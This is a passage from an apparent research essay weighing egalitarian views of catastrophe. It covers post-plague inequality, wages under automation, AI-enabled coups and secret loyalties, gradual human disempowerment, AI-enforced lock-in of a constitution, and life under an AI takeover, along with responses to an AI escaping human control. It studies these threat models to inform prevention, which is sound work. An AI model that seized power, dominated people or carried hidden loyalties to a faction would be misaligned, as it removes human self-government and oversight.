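Counting the dead could reverse the fall in inequality recorded in Prato after the plague. If a share q of the population dies and we count the victims as people with nothing, the Gini coefficient for victims and survivors together is q + (1 − q)G, where G is the coefficient among survivors. If half of Prato's people died, the combined figure would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.487, or about 0.74, which is higher than the 0.703 recorded before the plague. It would have fallen below 0.703 only if fewer than about 42% had died.

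If the coefficient started at 0.703, a disaster that killed more than about 70% of people would increase inequality on this measure even if the survivors were perfectly equal.

A telic egalitarian who counts the dead could therefore regard the Black Death as a disaster for equality. A relational egalitarian could reply that labourers who no longer had to accept a lord's terms lived more nearly as equals, whatever happened to the dead. Many surviving labourers were better off, so this was not quite the levelling down that Parfit described, in which nobody gains. But their gains came from a catastrophe that no egalitarian would choose as a way to raise wages.

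### When disasters have levelled

Mass death has not always reduced inequality, as Verona shows, and inequality has sometimes fallen without it. The world wars greatly reduced inequality in Britain and the United States, though both countries lost only a small share of their people. In cases like these, the rich lost wealth they could not quickly rebuild.

Wars can reduce inequality by destroying capital. Germany suffered both severe plague and the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, and its Gini coefficient fell from just under 0.68 in about 1600 to 0.62 by 1650 and 0.59 by 1700. Piedmont, in north-western Italy, had a similar plague but little fighting on its own territory, and inequality there kept rising. Alfani and his colleagues conclude that the war caused most of the German decline. The First World War wiped out 59% of the wealth of Britain's 1,500 richest dynasties, compared with 38% for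 the population as a whole. Rich people own more financial assets, which can lose value through inflation or be seized by foreign governments even when physical property is undamaged.

Levelling also depends on who pays for the disaster. In the Republic of Venice around 1550, the poorest tenth of people paid 5.4–6% of their income to the central state, while the richest 5% paid 3.9–4.4%. Under such a system, a war that raised taxes made inequality worse. By the end of the Second World War, the top rate of income tax was 94% in the United States and 97.5% in Britain. Governments that had conscripted workers found it harder to refuse to tax the rich. Inequality in western countries then kept falling until the 1970s, which Alfani attributes largely to redistribution and the welfare state. This counts against the strongest form of Scheidel's thesis, since peacetime governments achieved part of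 the levelling. In a *Book Review* of *The Great Leveler*, Roberto Iacono hopes that scholars will study peaceful routes to equality more.

When a disaster kills people but spares property, as plague does, whether survivors become more equal has depended more on workers and heirs. For inequality to fall, employers have to need the surviving workers, the workers have to have somewhere else to go and enough freedom to get there, and large estates have to break up through inheritance or sale. These conditions held in much of western Europe after the Black Death, partly because plague had been absent for centuries and few landowning families had arranged their property to withstand it.

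A disaster makes survivors more equal only if it also weakens the people who can use force. After the First World War, income inequality in Italy and Germany began to rise again once fascist governments had broken workers' bargaining power. In Mexico, the epidemics killed mostly workers and left the Spanish strong enough to keep forcing the survivors to work.

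## Would recovery after an AI disaster produce a hierarchical society?

After the Black Death, surviving labourers gained where landlords needed them and could not stop them from leaving. An employer with enough capable machines needs fewer people, so whether an AI disaster would help surviving workers depends on how much of the work machines were doing before it and how many still ran afterwards.

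### Would scarce workers still earn more?

A small model shows how much the machines matter. Let K be ordinary capital such as buildings, vehicles and tools, H the work people do, and M the work of machines that can replace people at any task. H and M together make up the economy's effective labour, and output is:

Y = K^(1/3) × (H + M)^(2/3)

If employers pay people what one more unit of work adds to output, the wage is:

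w = (2/3) × (K / (H + M))^(1/3)

The table shows what happens when a disaster kills half the population and half the workforce.

| Who did the work before | What the disaster destroys besides people | Change in wages | Change in output per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People did all of it | Nothing | +26% | +26% |
| Machines did nine tenths | Nothing | +1.7% | +93% |
| Machines did nine tenths | Half the machines and half the other capital | None | None |
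| Machines did nine tenths | All the machines | +171% | −73% |
| Machines did nine tenths | All the machines and 95% of the other capital | None | −90% |

If people do all the work, halving the number of workers doubles the capital per worker and raises wages by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. But if machines do nine tenths of the work, halving the number of workers cuts effective labour only from 100 to 95, so wages rise by a factor of (100/95)^(1/3), or about 1.017. Output falls by only 3% and is shared among half as many people, so the average survivor is nearly twice as rich as before, but almost the whole gain goes to the owners of the machines and other capital.

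The economy of late 2026 is much closer to the first case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts labour's share of American output at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. In the model, people would earn less than 7% of output once machines did nine tenths of the work. AI agents can now do much of what people do on a computer, but general-purpose robots are still mostly in trials. The survivors' most urgent jobs would be physical ones, like growing food and repairing power lines, so a disaster in the next few years would probably still leave employers short of workers, though perhaps not of programmers.

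A later disaster might destroy the AI along with its power supply. In the model, wages then rise by 171% even though output per survivor falls by 73%, because workers' share of output rises from a fifteenth to two thirds. Owners lose most of what they had, which would reduce inequality, as the destruction of wealth did in the world wars. People who lived on public payments funded by taxes on the machines also lose most of what they had.

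Any rise in wages would also be fragile. If AI had been running the factories and the power grid, much of the other capital would stop working too, and wages would rise only if more than 5% of it remained usable. The survivors might not know how to do the jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills well before machines take over the work, because they can see it coming. Employers might also hold wages down by force, as lords in eastern Europe did.

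### Who would own what is left?

If machines outlast their owners, inequality after the disaster depends heavily on who inherits them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, considers how full automation would affect inequality without a disaster. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth grows more concentrated from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools were of little use without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of national income in developed countries, but that share could approach 100% once robots can do the work.

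Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. Income could be more unequal still, because about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in housing, which contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Ownership of public shares is more concentrated than wealth overall, with a Gini coefficient that seems to be well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of where the coefficient for income might settle. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

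Mass death would probably make some of this worse. If half the people died and the buildings stood, there would be roughly two homes for every household that needed one, and a family whose only asset was a house would find few buyers for it. A family that owned part of a robot factory would be much better off. If industry failed altogether, farmland would matter more than houses or factories, even though natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income, because people who could not buy food would need somewhere to grow it.

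Trammell and Patel expect a modern equivalent of the entails that kept rich Italian families' estates whole. Families can already set up trusts that pay their descendants without letting them spend the capital, and AI trustees may be much better than human ones at sticking to instructions. Courts had to enforce entails, but a trustee that also controlled the machines might not need courts.

Poor countries catch up with rich ones mainly by importing equipment that makes their underused labour more productive, and full automation would also remove that route. Indian farmers might outlive most Americans in a nuclear winter but, despite their numbers, have little advantage over a smaller country that had kept its robots.

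In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but thinks the share would reach 100% only in a special case, where either people have no advantage at any task or capital grows faster than labour forever. For capital to grow forever, its return after depreciation must always stay above the 3–5% a year that savers want in return for delaying spending. Shortages of land or energy could push the return below that level. Technological progress could too, because a machine that next year's model makes obsolete has to earn back its cost quickly. Albrecht therefore takes seriously a world in which capital receives 50%, 60% or even 70% of income and workers still matter.

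The wage table assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people, which is the assumption Albrecht objects to. If some jobs still needed a person, the death of half the workforce would raise wages by more than 1.7%. How much more depends on which jobs those were, and nobody knows that yet.

Some work may require a person by definition. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses "human-intrinsic" goods, which robots can't supply however capable they are. In an interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas makes a similar point about what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. Such work might keep its price because people stay scarce when everything else becomes plentiful.

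The money might not satisfy a relational egalitarian (Imas uses "relational" in an unrelated sense). A musician or a teacher can be paid for being human and still be her audience's equal. But if a few families owned nearly everything, much of the demand for human company would come from them, and some of the best-paid jobs might be in their households. O'Neill's list of egalitarian complaints includes servility and being in another person's power, and good wages don't remove either. The complaint against an ownership society is that most people would live on what the owners chose to buy from them or give them.

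Taxes could change that. Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They point out that redistribution should become easier in one respect, since nobody would need the prospect of riches as a reason to work. But capital can move. If investors put all new investment into whichever of two countries taxes it less, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Albrecht objects that as long as workers still contribute to production, a tax on capital hurts them too. That objection would be strongest after a disaster that destroyed a lot of equipment and left people to rebuild it.

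Trammell and Patel also consider whether people who are no longer needed for production could keep political power. They suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed, and that with some imagination a society might share that ability widely enough to give everyone a say. This seems less likely after a disaster. If someone had just killed a billion people with an engineered virus, the survivors would have strong reasons to let a government take that ability away from everyone else.

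### Seizing power in an emergency

A country in ruins might hand power to whoever could restore order, and AI could make it hard to take back. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a state, even one with established democratic institutions. People who wanted to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, and those people could refuse. AI systems could replace them. The report is most concerned about three possibilities:

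- Leaders could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people later rely on.
- A few people could have sole access to the systems that are best at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Replacing people with machines can make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs the support of 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of going along, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If machines replace all but three of them, the chance rises to about 51%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their choices are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

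Davidson and his co-authors wrote about functioning states, but a disaster would make several of these steps easier. Some of the 20 commanders might be dead and the rest out of contact. A government that had lost half its police would welcome machines that could patrol a city and hand out rations, and citizens probably would too. Emergency powers become dangerous if the person who holds them can keep them after the emergency without anyone's cooperation.

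The same report recommends that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and that no single person or office control the most powerful ones. These safeguards need auditors, rival institutions and time, which would all be scarce after a disaster. Safeguards already built into the systems would be more likely to hold than ones people have to apply by hand.

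A dictator could rule without creating much material inequality. If the ruler ate the same ration as everyone else, a telic egalitarian who looked only at welfare would find little wrong. A relational egalitarian would object that everyone else needed one person's permission to eat. A kind ruler would improve people's lives, but the objection would still apply because the ruler could withdraw that kindness at any time.

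### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people fairly well mainly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials, and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced. Even totalitarian states have needed guards. If AI did these jobs better and more cheaply, people might still vote and choose what to buy, but governments and companies would lose much less by ignoring them.

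Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, give some idea of what this might look like. They depend less on taxing their citizens, who tend to take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the revenue to keep the army and other important groups loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become similarly independent of its people, and it would also have machines to police them.

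Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder form, people may be richer than today, but they have less and less influence over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the more extreme form, they can't meet their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that only humans use.

Recovery could speed this up. A government short of farmers and engineers would have strong reasons to automate their work. Each step would be sensible, and many would save lives. Neighbouring states would be under pressure to do the same. By the time the population had recovered, institutions might no longer depend on people.

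*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI keeps progressing without interruption. A disaster could interrupt that progress. If it destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, people would regain their bargaining power for as long as the chip shortage lasted. A disaster that killed people but spared the data centres would weaken their bargaining power further.

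The relational objection is harder to state here, because perhaps no person would rank above the rest. Citizens could be equals, with the same vote and income, while AI systems that none of them could understand or challenge made the decisions. They would all have lost self-government, and relational egalitarians disagree about whether equality requires self-government or only the absence of human superiors.

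### Equal and powerless under AI rule

Survivors of an AI takeover could face an extreme form of this problem. If AIs spared people because of a slight preference for keeping them alive, as Greenblatt expects, they might give everyone the same food and housing. Wealth from before the takeover would no longer matter. The Gini coefficient among humans could be zero, and no human would have power over another.

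A telic egalitarian who counts only the living humans might consider this the most equal society in history. A prioritarian would ask how good people's lives were. A deontic egalitarian could object that the people who built the AIs acted unjustly, and that the AIs did too, if they are capable of acting unjustly.

Whether a relational egalitarian should call the survivors unequal to the AI depends on what counts as domination. Bad weather can confine people to their homes, but it doesn't outrank them. An AI that understood what people wanted, set rules for them and punished disobedience would be much more like a master, whether or not it was conscious. If domination means living at the mercy of something that chooses how to treat you, the survivors are dominated. If it can exist only between members of a community who could have been equals, the survivors have lost their freedom, and perhaps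 their dignity, but this loss isn't a form of inequality. The first account seems better to me, and it would probably seem better to most people living under such an AI.

The equality might not last either. An AI that ruled millions of people might find it convenient to govern through some of them, who would then have favours to hand out. Kulveit and colleagues offer a milder comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and reach larger audiences, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Human life under AI rule could likewise flourish but have little influence on what happened next.

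### Why might the hierarchy last?

Earlier hierarchies ended partly because rulers died, their heirs wanted different things, and their officials reinterpreted the rules. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. It draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which defines a feature of society as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, even if society can keep changing in other ways.

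Their central example is a dominant power that wants its constitution to last forever. It could proceed in four steps:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AI authority over the police and the army, whose machines also obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
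4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that its successors haven't drifted from their purpose.

The last step has no historical precedent. Judges argue about what the authors of the American constitution meant, but nobody can ask them.

Forethought adds that a ruler might live indefinitely, or might leave behind an AI that imitates his personality and staff his government with copies of it. It also suggests that a regime might be able to choose the values of the people born under it. Such a regime would need little surveillance, because its subjects would sincerely approve of it. This is a problem for anyone who objects to inequality because it makes people feel humiliated or resentful, since its subjects would feel neither way. A relational egalitarian can reply that a person designed to accept a lower rank has been wronged more deeply than one who merely puts up with it.

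Lock-in also does not require a world government. One country could lock in its own institutions if defence had become much easier than attack. Two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AI enforced in both.

How likely all this is remains very uncertain. Holden Karnofsky, who did a lot to popularise the idea of lock-in, named it as one of the weakest points in his argument about the importance of this century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided a fuller argument, but it still relies on technology that nobody has built.

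### What could undo it?

A hierarchy that machines enforce can last only as long as the machines do, which could be a serious weakness after a disaster. Making advanced chips takes specialised suppliers in many countries, and some of them would be gone. If a tenth of a ruler's machines failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 12% would be left after 20 years. Copies of an AI's weights are useless without working computers. The ruler would have to rebuild an industrial base before the old equipment wore out, which would take a great many skilled people.

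Skilled workers could bargain with a ruler who depended on them. Engineers who keep a power station running can also shut it down, and a ruler who killed them would lose the electricity. Rulers would probably depend on such workers most in the first years, so the terms the workers obtain then may matter more than any they could demand once robots can maintain other robots.

People could also leave, as Kemp's early farmers did, since a very severe disaster would leave most of the world empty again. With 80 million survivors, there would be about 1.7 square kilometres of land outside Antarctica for every person. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, empty land gives workers a better alternative to staying. But much of it would be desert, ice or forest, or too cold to farm in a nuclear winter, and few people from cities could live off the rest. Drones could also make leaving far more dangerous than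 it was for early farmers.

Rival groups can overthrow a regime, shelter people who flee it, or show its subjects that other arrangements are possible. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push each one to give AI more control, since a country that kept people in charge of its army or economy might lose to one that didn't. Rivals therefore protect people better from a single permanent ruler than from a gradual loss of influence to machines.

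Finally, the system could break down. A constitution can contain contradictions that appear only in circumstances its drafters did not foresee. If every copy of the enforcing AI has the same flaw, storing copies in many places offers no protection. A breakdown would not necessarily free anyone, though, because a population that had depended on the system for food might starve when it failed.

These weaknesses suggest that the most severe disasters may not be the most likely to lead to permanent hierarchy. A pandemic that killed half of humanity but left data centres, factories and power stations intact could give a ruler an emergency to exploit and the means to make their rule permanent. A disaster that killed 99% would probably deprive rulers of this infrastructure, at least for a long time. Warlords and landlords might still dominate the survivors, but they would have to rely on other people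 to do it, as past rulers did.

### Fast recovery and slow recovery

*Population After a Catastrophe*, written for the research group CEARCH, considers how a world that had fallen to 1 billion people might grow back to 8 billion. At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, it would take about 2,000 years. If women averaged four children who survived to adulthood, it would take three generations. The report argues that neither is likely. Survivors from countries with small families would mostly still want small families, and if they rebuilt industry quickly, birth rates would soon fall again. The population would then peak well below today's level.

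Societies whose populations recovered fully would be unusual, and some would be unattractive. The report suggests that authoritarian governments, rigid roles for women or long civil conflict could each keep birth rates high, though a shared determination to rebuild might do so too. Its examples of high fertility in modern countries are mostly strict religious communities such as the Hutterites in the United States. These are weak evidence about a world after a catastrophe, and Israel, a wealthy democracy, has kept its birth rate above replacement. But the report does identify a hierarchy that measures of wealth would miss, since a society could divide land equally between households and still give women no say over how many children they had.

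Robots would change these pressures. A government without them would need workers and soldiers, and so would have reasons to control labourers and mothers. If it had plenty of robots, it would need neither forced labour nor more births, and might leave people alone or neglect them.

For egalitarians, the one great advantage of slow recovery by scattered groups is that no group could impose its order on everyone. Some communities would be brutal and others fairly equal, and people might be able to move between them. But the harm would be enormous. Generations would live with high child mortality, and according to the report, a long period of slow growth would put germ theory, women's rights and children's education at risk of being forgotten. A community could also fail to develop any further, or die out.

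Fast recovery would spare people much of that suffering, and survivors' memories of equal citizenship might still shape the new institutions. But if one group led the recovery, others could soon be unable to catch up. Suppose two groups both have robot factories that double in number every year, and one starts five years before the other. The leader will always have 32 times as many. If its factories instead double every six months, that ratio keeps growing. Where labour limits production, by contrast, the leader's returns fall and the follower has a chance to catch up. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined.

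From a relational point of view, the most promising pattern is a fast recovery in which several groups keep working machines and none can cut off another's food or power. The groups would still face competitive pressure to automate faster than their citizens would like. An AI-enforced treaty could limit this race, and it would be safer with a fixed end date, so that people who signed it while hungry and frightened did not bind everyone born after them.

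## Should egalitarians give less priority to extinction and more to severity and recovery?

Governments and charities have to divide limited money between preventing extinction, making disasters less deadly and making recovery fairer. How an egalitarian should divide it depends heavily on whether she counts only people alive now or also the generations who might follow.

### Counting only people alive now

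W, the measure of average welfare minus a penalty for the gap between the dead and the living, was:

W = (1 − q)(1 − λq)h

Here h is the welfare each person had ahead of them and λ is the weight on equality. As the severity q rises, W falls at a rate of (1 + λ − 2λq)h. A utilitarian sets λ to zero, so each extra death lowers W by the same amount whatever the death toll. The factor 1 + λ − 2λq is therefore the ratio of the weight an egalitarian gives to one more death to the weight a utilitarian gives it.

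| Severity q | Weight of one more death if λ = 0.5 | Weight if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The first deaths in a disaster increase inequality, because each victim becomes worse off than almost everyone else. Once nearly everyone has died, further deaths reduce inequality, because each leaves one fewer survivor who is better off than the dead.

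This gives an egalitarian a reason to care more about saving lives in a moderate disaster than about saving the last few people in a terrible one. Suppose one policy would keep a disaster's death toll to 9% of humanity instead of 10%, and another would let 1% of people survive a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. Each saves about 80 million lives, but with λ = 1, the first counts for 181 times as much as the second. Many egalitarians will find that hard to accept, since the people saved gain as much in either case. This is another reason to doubt that λ could be so high.

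The formula moves weight from some deaths to others, but the average weight across all deaths, from the first to the last, is exactly 1, so extinction as a whole counts for as much as it does for a utilitarian. With λ = 1, no death counts for more than twice its utilitarian weight. Concern for equality can therefore change the ranking of two risks only when a utilitarian would already rate them fairly close.

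The two AI risks may be close enough for egalitarians and utilitarians to rank them differently. The tournament experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 9% for an AI disaster with survivors and 3% for extinction. A utilitarian who ignored later generations would worry more about the disasters with survivors if each killed over a third of humanity. An egalitarian with λ = 1 would do so if each killed more than about 18%.

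These figures assume that people were equal beforehand, so they don't depend on who dies. Who dies did matter in the earlier illustration, where a disaster killed half of a population that was already unequal. If we compare whole lives and set λ to 1, the loss in that case is 20 units of welfare per person when the survivors are a random half and 22.5, an eighth more, when they are the richer half. For a telic egalitarian, then, the number of deaths usually matters much more than who dies.

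### Adding future generations

Once future people count, a disaster with survivors can compete with extinction only by damaging the future too. Let p be the probability of a non-extinction disaster, r the chance that it leads to a lasting hierarchy, δ the share of the future's value that the hierarchy destroys, and e the probability of extinction. The two concerns balance when:

p × r × δ = e

The condition leaves out the immediate deaths and assumes that a society which escapes lasting hierarchy recovers completely.

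With p at 9% and e at 3%, r × δ has to equal one third. If every disaster with survivors led to a lasting hierarchy (r = 1), the hierarchy would have to destroy a third of the future's value (δ = 1/3). If only one in five did (r = 0.2), δ would have to be about 1.67, which would make the future worse than no future at all. Anyone who thinks life under the hierarchy would still be better than extinction therefore needs r to be above one third.

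Suppose everyone has a welfare of 100 in one future, while in another, hierarchical future a tenth of people have 100 and the rest have less. The loss δ reaches one third if the other nine tenths average 63. It reaches 1.67 if they average −85, which means their lives are nearly as bad as the privileged tenth's are good. Penalising inequality itself with λ = 1 changes these thresholds only to 66 and −68, so most of the loss comes from the low welfare of the lower ranks.

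The hierarchy would also have to last a very long time to destroy much of the future's value. If the future consists of a billion equally valuable years, a hierarchy that made life worthless for 10,000 of them would destroy only 0.001% of that value. To destroy a third, it would have to survive for more than 300 million years, which only lock-in could make possible.

Those in Parfit's second group who hope above all for a just world community could still accept a high δ. So could a relational egalitarian who thinks that permanent subjection takes away more than welfare figures measure. Someone who believes that a life of slavery is worse than never existing could put δ above 1.

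A high r is harder to defend, because survivors of past disasters often became more equal and past hierarchies eventually fell. But after a successful AI takeover, r could be close to 1 if rule by AI counts as a hierarchy. Greenblatt estimated that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and a 75% chance of leaving survivors, so δ would again have to be about one third. It is quite reasonable to think that humanity would lose a third of its future's value if it never governed itself again.

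People who see no moral reason to create happy lives would much more readily give severity and recovery as much priority as extinction. On their view, extinction harms the people it kills, but a lasting hierarchy also harms everyone born into it. Schmidt and Juijn (2023) make the related point in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* that such views can still support efforts to improve the future for whoever will live in it.

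Since δ is a moral judgement, experts on risk have no special authority to set it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that researchers should separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. They criticise an influential definition of existential risk under which a sustainable and equal society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe. An egalitarian might put the loss in that future at close to zero. Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate about such questions, because only a small, unrepresentative group has answered them so far.

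### The balance for different disasters

The required size of r × δ varies enormously with the cause of the disaster. The table uses the medians from the 2022 tournament and John Clark Levin's estimates for superintelligence. As before, it subtracts the extinction estimates from the catastrophe estimates, which is only a rough method.

| Cause and forecasters | Disaster with survivors (p) | Extinction (e) | r × δ needed for balance |
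|---|---|---|---|
| AI, domain experts | 9% | 3% | 0.33 |
| AI, superforecasters | 1.75% | 0.38% | 0.22 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 3.9% | 0.074% | 0.02 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.79% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Superintelligence, Levin | 8% | 29% | 3.6 |

On Levin's figures, extinction from AI remains a greater concern than AI disasters that humanity survives, unless life after such a disaster is far worse than no life at all. For nuclear war and engineered pandemics, on the same figures, the disasters humanity survives become the greater concern if each one reduces the future's value by as little as 1% or 2%.

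Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, reached a similar conclusion without appealing to equality. He guessed that catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people pose roughly the same total threat to humanity's long-term potential as outright extinction, because they are much likelier and civilisation might not fully recover from one. Nobody knows exactly why science, democracy and tolerance advanced so far in the past few centuries, and almost no event in that time has killed even 5% of humanity. Beckstead compared civilisation to a sapling whose inexperienced owner couldn't be confident that it would still become a great tree after losing 40% of its branches.

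He thought recovery was considerably more likely than not. But he described how a long halt in scientific progress could give an authoritarian regime time to establish itself, after which technology might make its power permanent. He left AI aside as a possible exception, because extinction makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the risk from other causes.

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential. One version of its model, which draws partly on a survey of risk researchers, assumes a reduction of between 1% and 90%, with a middle value of about 9%. The other uses Sandberg's own range of 5–10%, with a middle value of about 7%. These guesses include a failure to rebuild as well as totalitarianism and bad values that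 later AI locks in, so hierarchy accounts for only part of them. The middle values are still several times higher than the 2% required for nuclear war, but far below the 33% required by the experts' AI figures.

The case for giving extinction less priority is strongest when AI starts or worsens a disaster in which no one is trying to find the survivors, such as a war or a pandemic. When the danger is a hostile superintelligence, the case depends on how bad permanent human powerlessness would be.

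### How people compare near-extinction with extinction

Experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that most people would at first agree with the egalitarian who counts only the living. On her view, the first 80% of deaths account for 96% of the loss in W if λ = 1.

The experiments varied the question to find out why. The table shows the share of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from no disaster to 80%. It includes only participants who ranked no disaster best and extinction worst.

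| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

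Participants were more likely to treat extinction as special when the victims were animals, or when people were made sterile and nobody died, probably because they thought less about immediate suffering. In the American sample, the difference for sterility was small enough to be due to chance. The share of Oxford students who treated extinction as special rose from 37% in the plain version to 77% in the version with a wonderful future. Among people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, the share was already 86% in the plain version, though that group had only 28 people.

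Schubert and colleagues suspect that many participants neglected the long term and might move towards Parfit's view on reflection. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to share it. But the most favourable version described a world without war, crime or depression, and a population that had returned to its original size. If participants had instead read that a small class would permanently rule everyone else, fewer would probably have thought extinction so much worse.

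Even people who accept the figures in the balance condition may not set their priorities by multiplying them. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. The researchers asked some Americans to think first about a risk to everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the chance of extinction they thought would justify top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how they ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either.

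### Prevention and its alternatives

The balance condition compares the size of two problems, but a government also needs to know how much its money can reduce each one. Suppose r × δ is 0.1, so that disasters with survivors threaten 0.9% of the future's value and extinction threatens 3%. If the same budget could remove either a tenth of the smaller risk or a fiftieth of the larger one, spending it on disasters with survivors would save 0.09% of the future's value, while spending it on extinction would save 0.06%.

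The main measures affect different parts of the calculation.

| Measure | What it would mainly change | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI disasters | Lowers both p and e | Nobody can be sure it will work |
| Resilient food and trade | Lowers severity | Poor people may not be able to buy the food |
| Shared medicines | Lowers severity in a pandemic | Governments may keep supplies for themselves |
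| Public refuges | Turns some extinctions into near-extinctions | Few disasters would spare only the people inside |
| Limits on concentrated power | Lowers r and δ | An emergency may sweep the limits away |
| Lower inequality beforehand | May lower all of these | The evidence is indirect |

The figures largely support the Dance of Reason reader who thought that preventing the catastrophe may be the best way to prevent unequal survival. Suppose r × δ is one third, so that extinction and lasting hierarchy each carry an expected loss of 3% of the future's value. Preventing a tenth of all AI disasters would then save 0.6 percentage points of that value and many lives, while preventing a tenth of the hierarchies would save 0.3 points and prevent none of the deaths in the disaster itself.

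Prevention and recovery often don't cost the same. Denkenberger and colleagues note that work on preventing nuclear war already receives billions of dollars a year. They estimate that research and planning for emergency foods would cost tens of millions in total, or perhaps $190 million. An extra $10 million would therefore make much more difference to work on emergency foods. Preparing for recovery also helps with several disasters at once, including unforeseen ones that nobody tried to prevent.

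Successful prevention can also make the remaining disasters look worse, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains. Suppose that of every 12 possible disasters, 9 would allow a full recovery and 3 would be existential. A safety measure prevents 6 of the recoverable disasters and 1 of the existential ones. The recoverable share falls from 75% to 60%, although the world is much safer. Governments should judge such a measure by the total risk it removes, because anyone who looks only at the disasters that still happen could wrongly conclude that it failed.

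### Does preparing for survivors make leaders careless?

Leaders who expect many people to survive might take greater risks. Another reader of Dance of Reason worried that focusing on survivors could lead people to see a cataclysm as inevitable. The reader compared this to arguing that governments should give up on technologies that might stop climate change and only try to limit the harm.

Denkenberger and colleagues include this effect in their model, assuming that carelessness would cancel 1–10% of the benefit of preparing for a full-scale nuclear war. Sandberg's range is 0.1–1%. Both ranges are guesses, but carelessness would have to be much worse for preparation to do more harm than good. If preparations cut r × δ from 0.2 to 0.1, they would backfire only if they made extinction and disasters with survivors both more than 23% more likely.

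Preparation could also make leaders act more responsibly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers how governments might stop an AI system that had escaped human control. They might have to shut down computer networks or, in the worst cases, factories and the power supply. A long power cut could kill a great many people, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. They would be more willing to act if they knew that people would still have food and medicine.

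Caring about equality makes that decision harder. Suppose a shutdown would kill 10% of humanity, and doing nothing would carry a 20% chance of extinction. A utilitarian who counts only living people would easily choose the shutdown, since it would kill 10% of people rather than an expected 20%. With λ = 1, an egalitarian would value the losses at 19% and 20% of everyone's remaining welfare, which are nearly equal. Preparations that cut the deaths from a shutdown to 2% would reduce the first loss to about 4%. Counting future generations would add a strong reason to act in either case. The egalitarian would also care who had backup generators, since people who depended on medical equipment and couldn't afford a generator would be among the first to die.

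Leaders are most likely to be careless about risk when they can protect themselves separately from everyone else. An official with a private bunker has less to fear from a war than one who would have to queue for the same rations as other citizens. Public reserves of food and medicine are therefore less likely to encourage carelessness than shelters for leaders.

### Food, medicines and refuges

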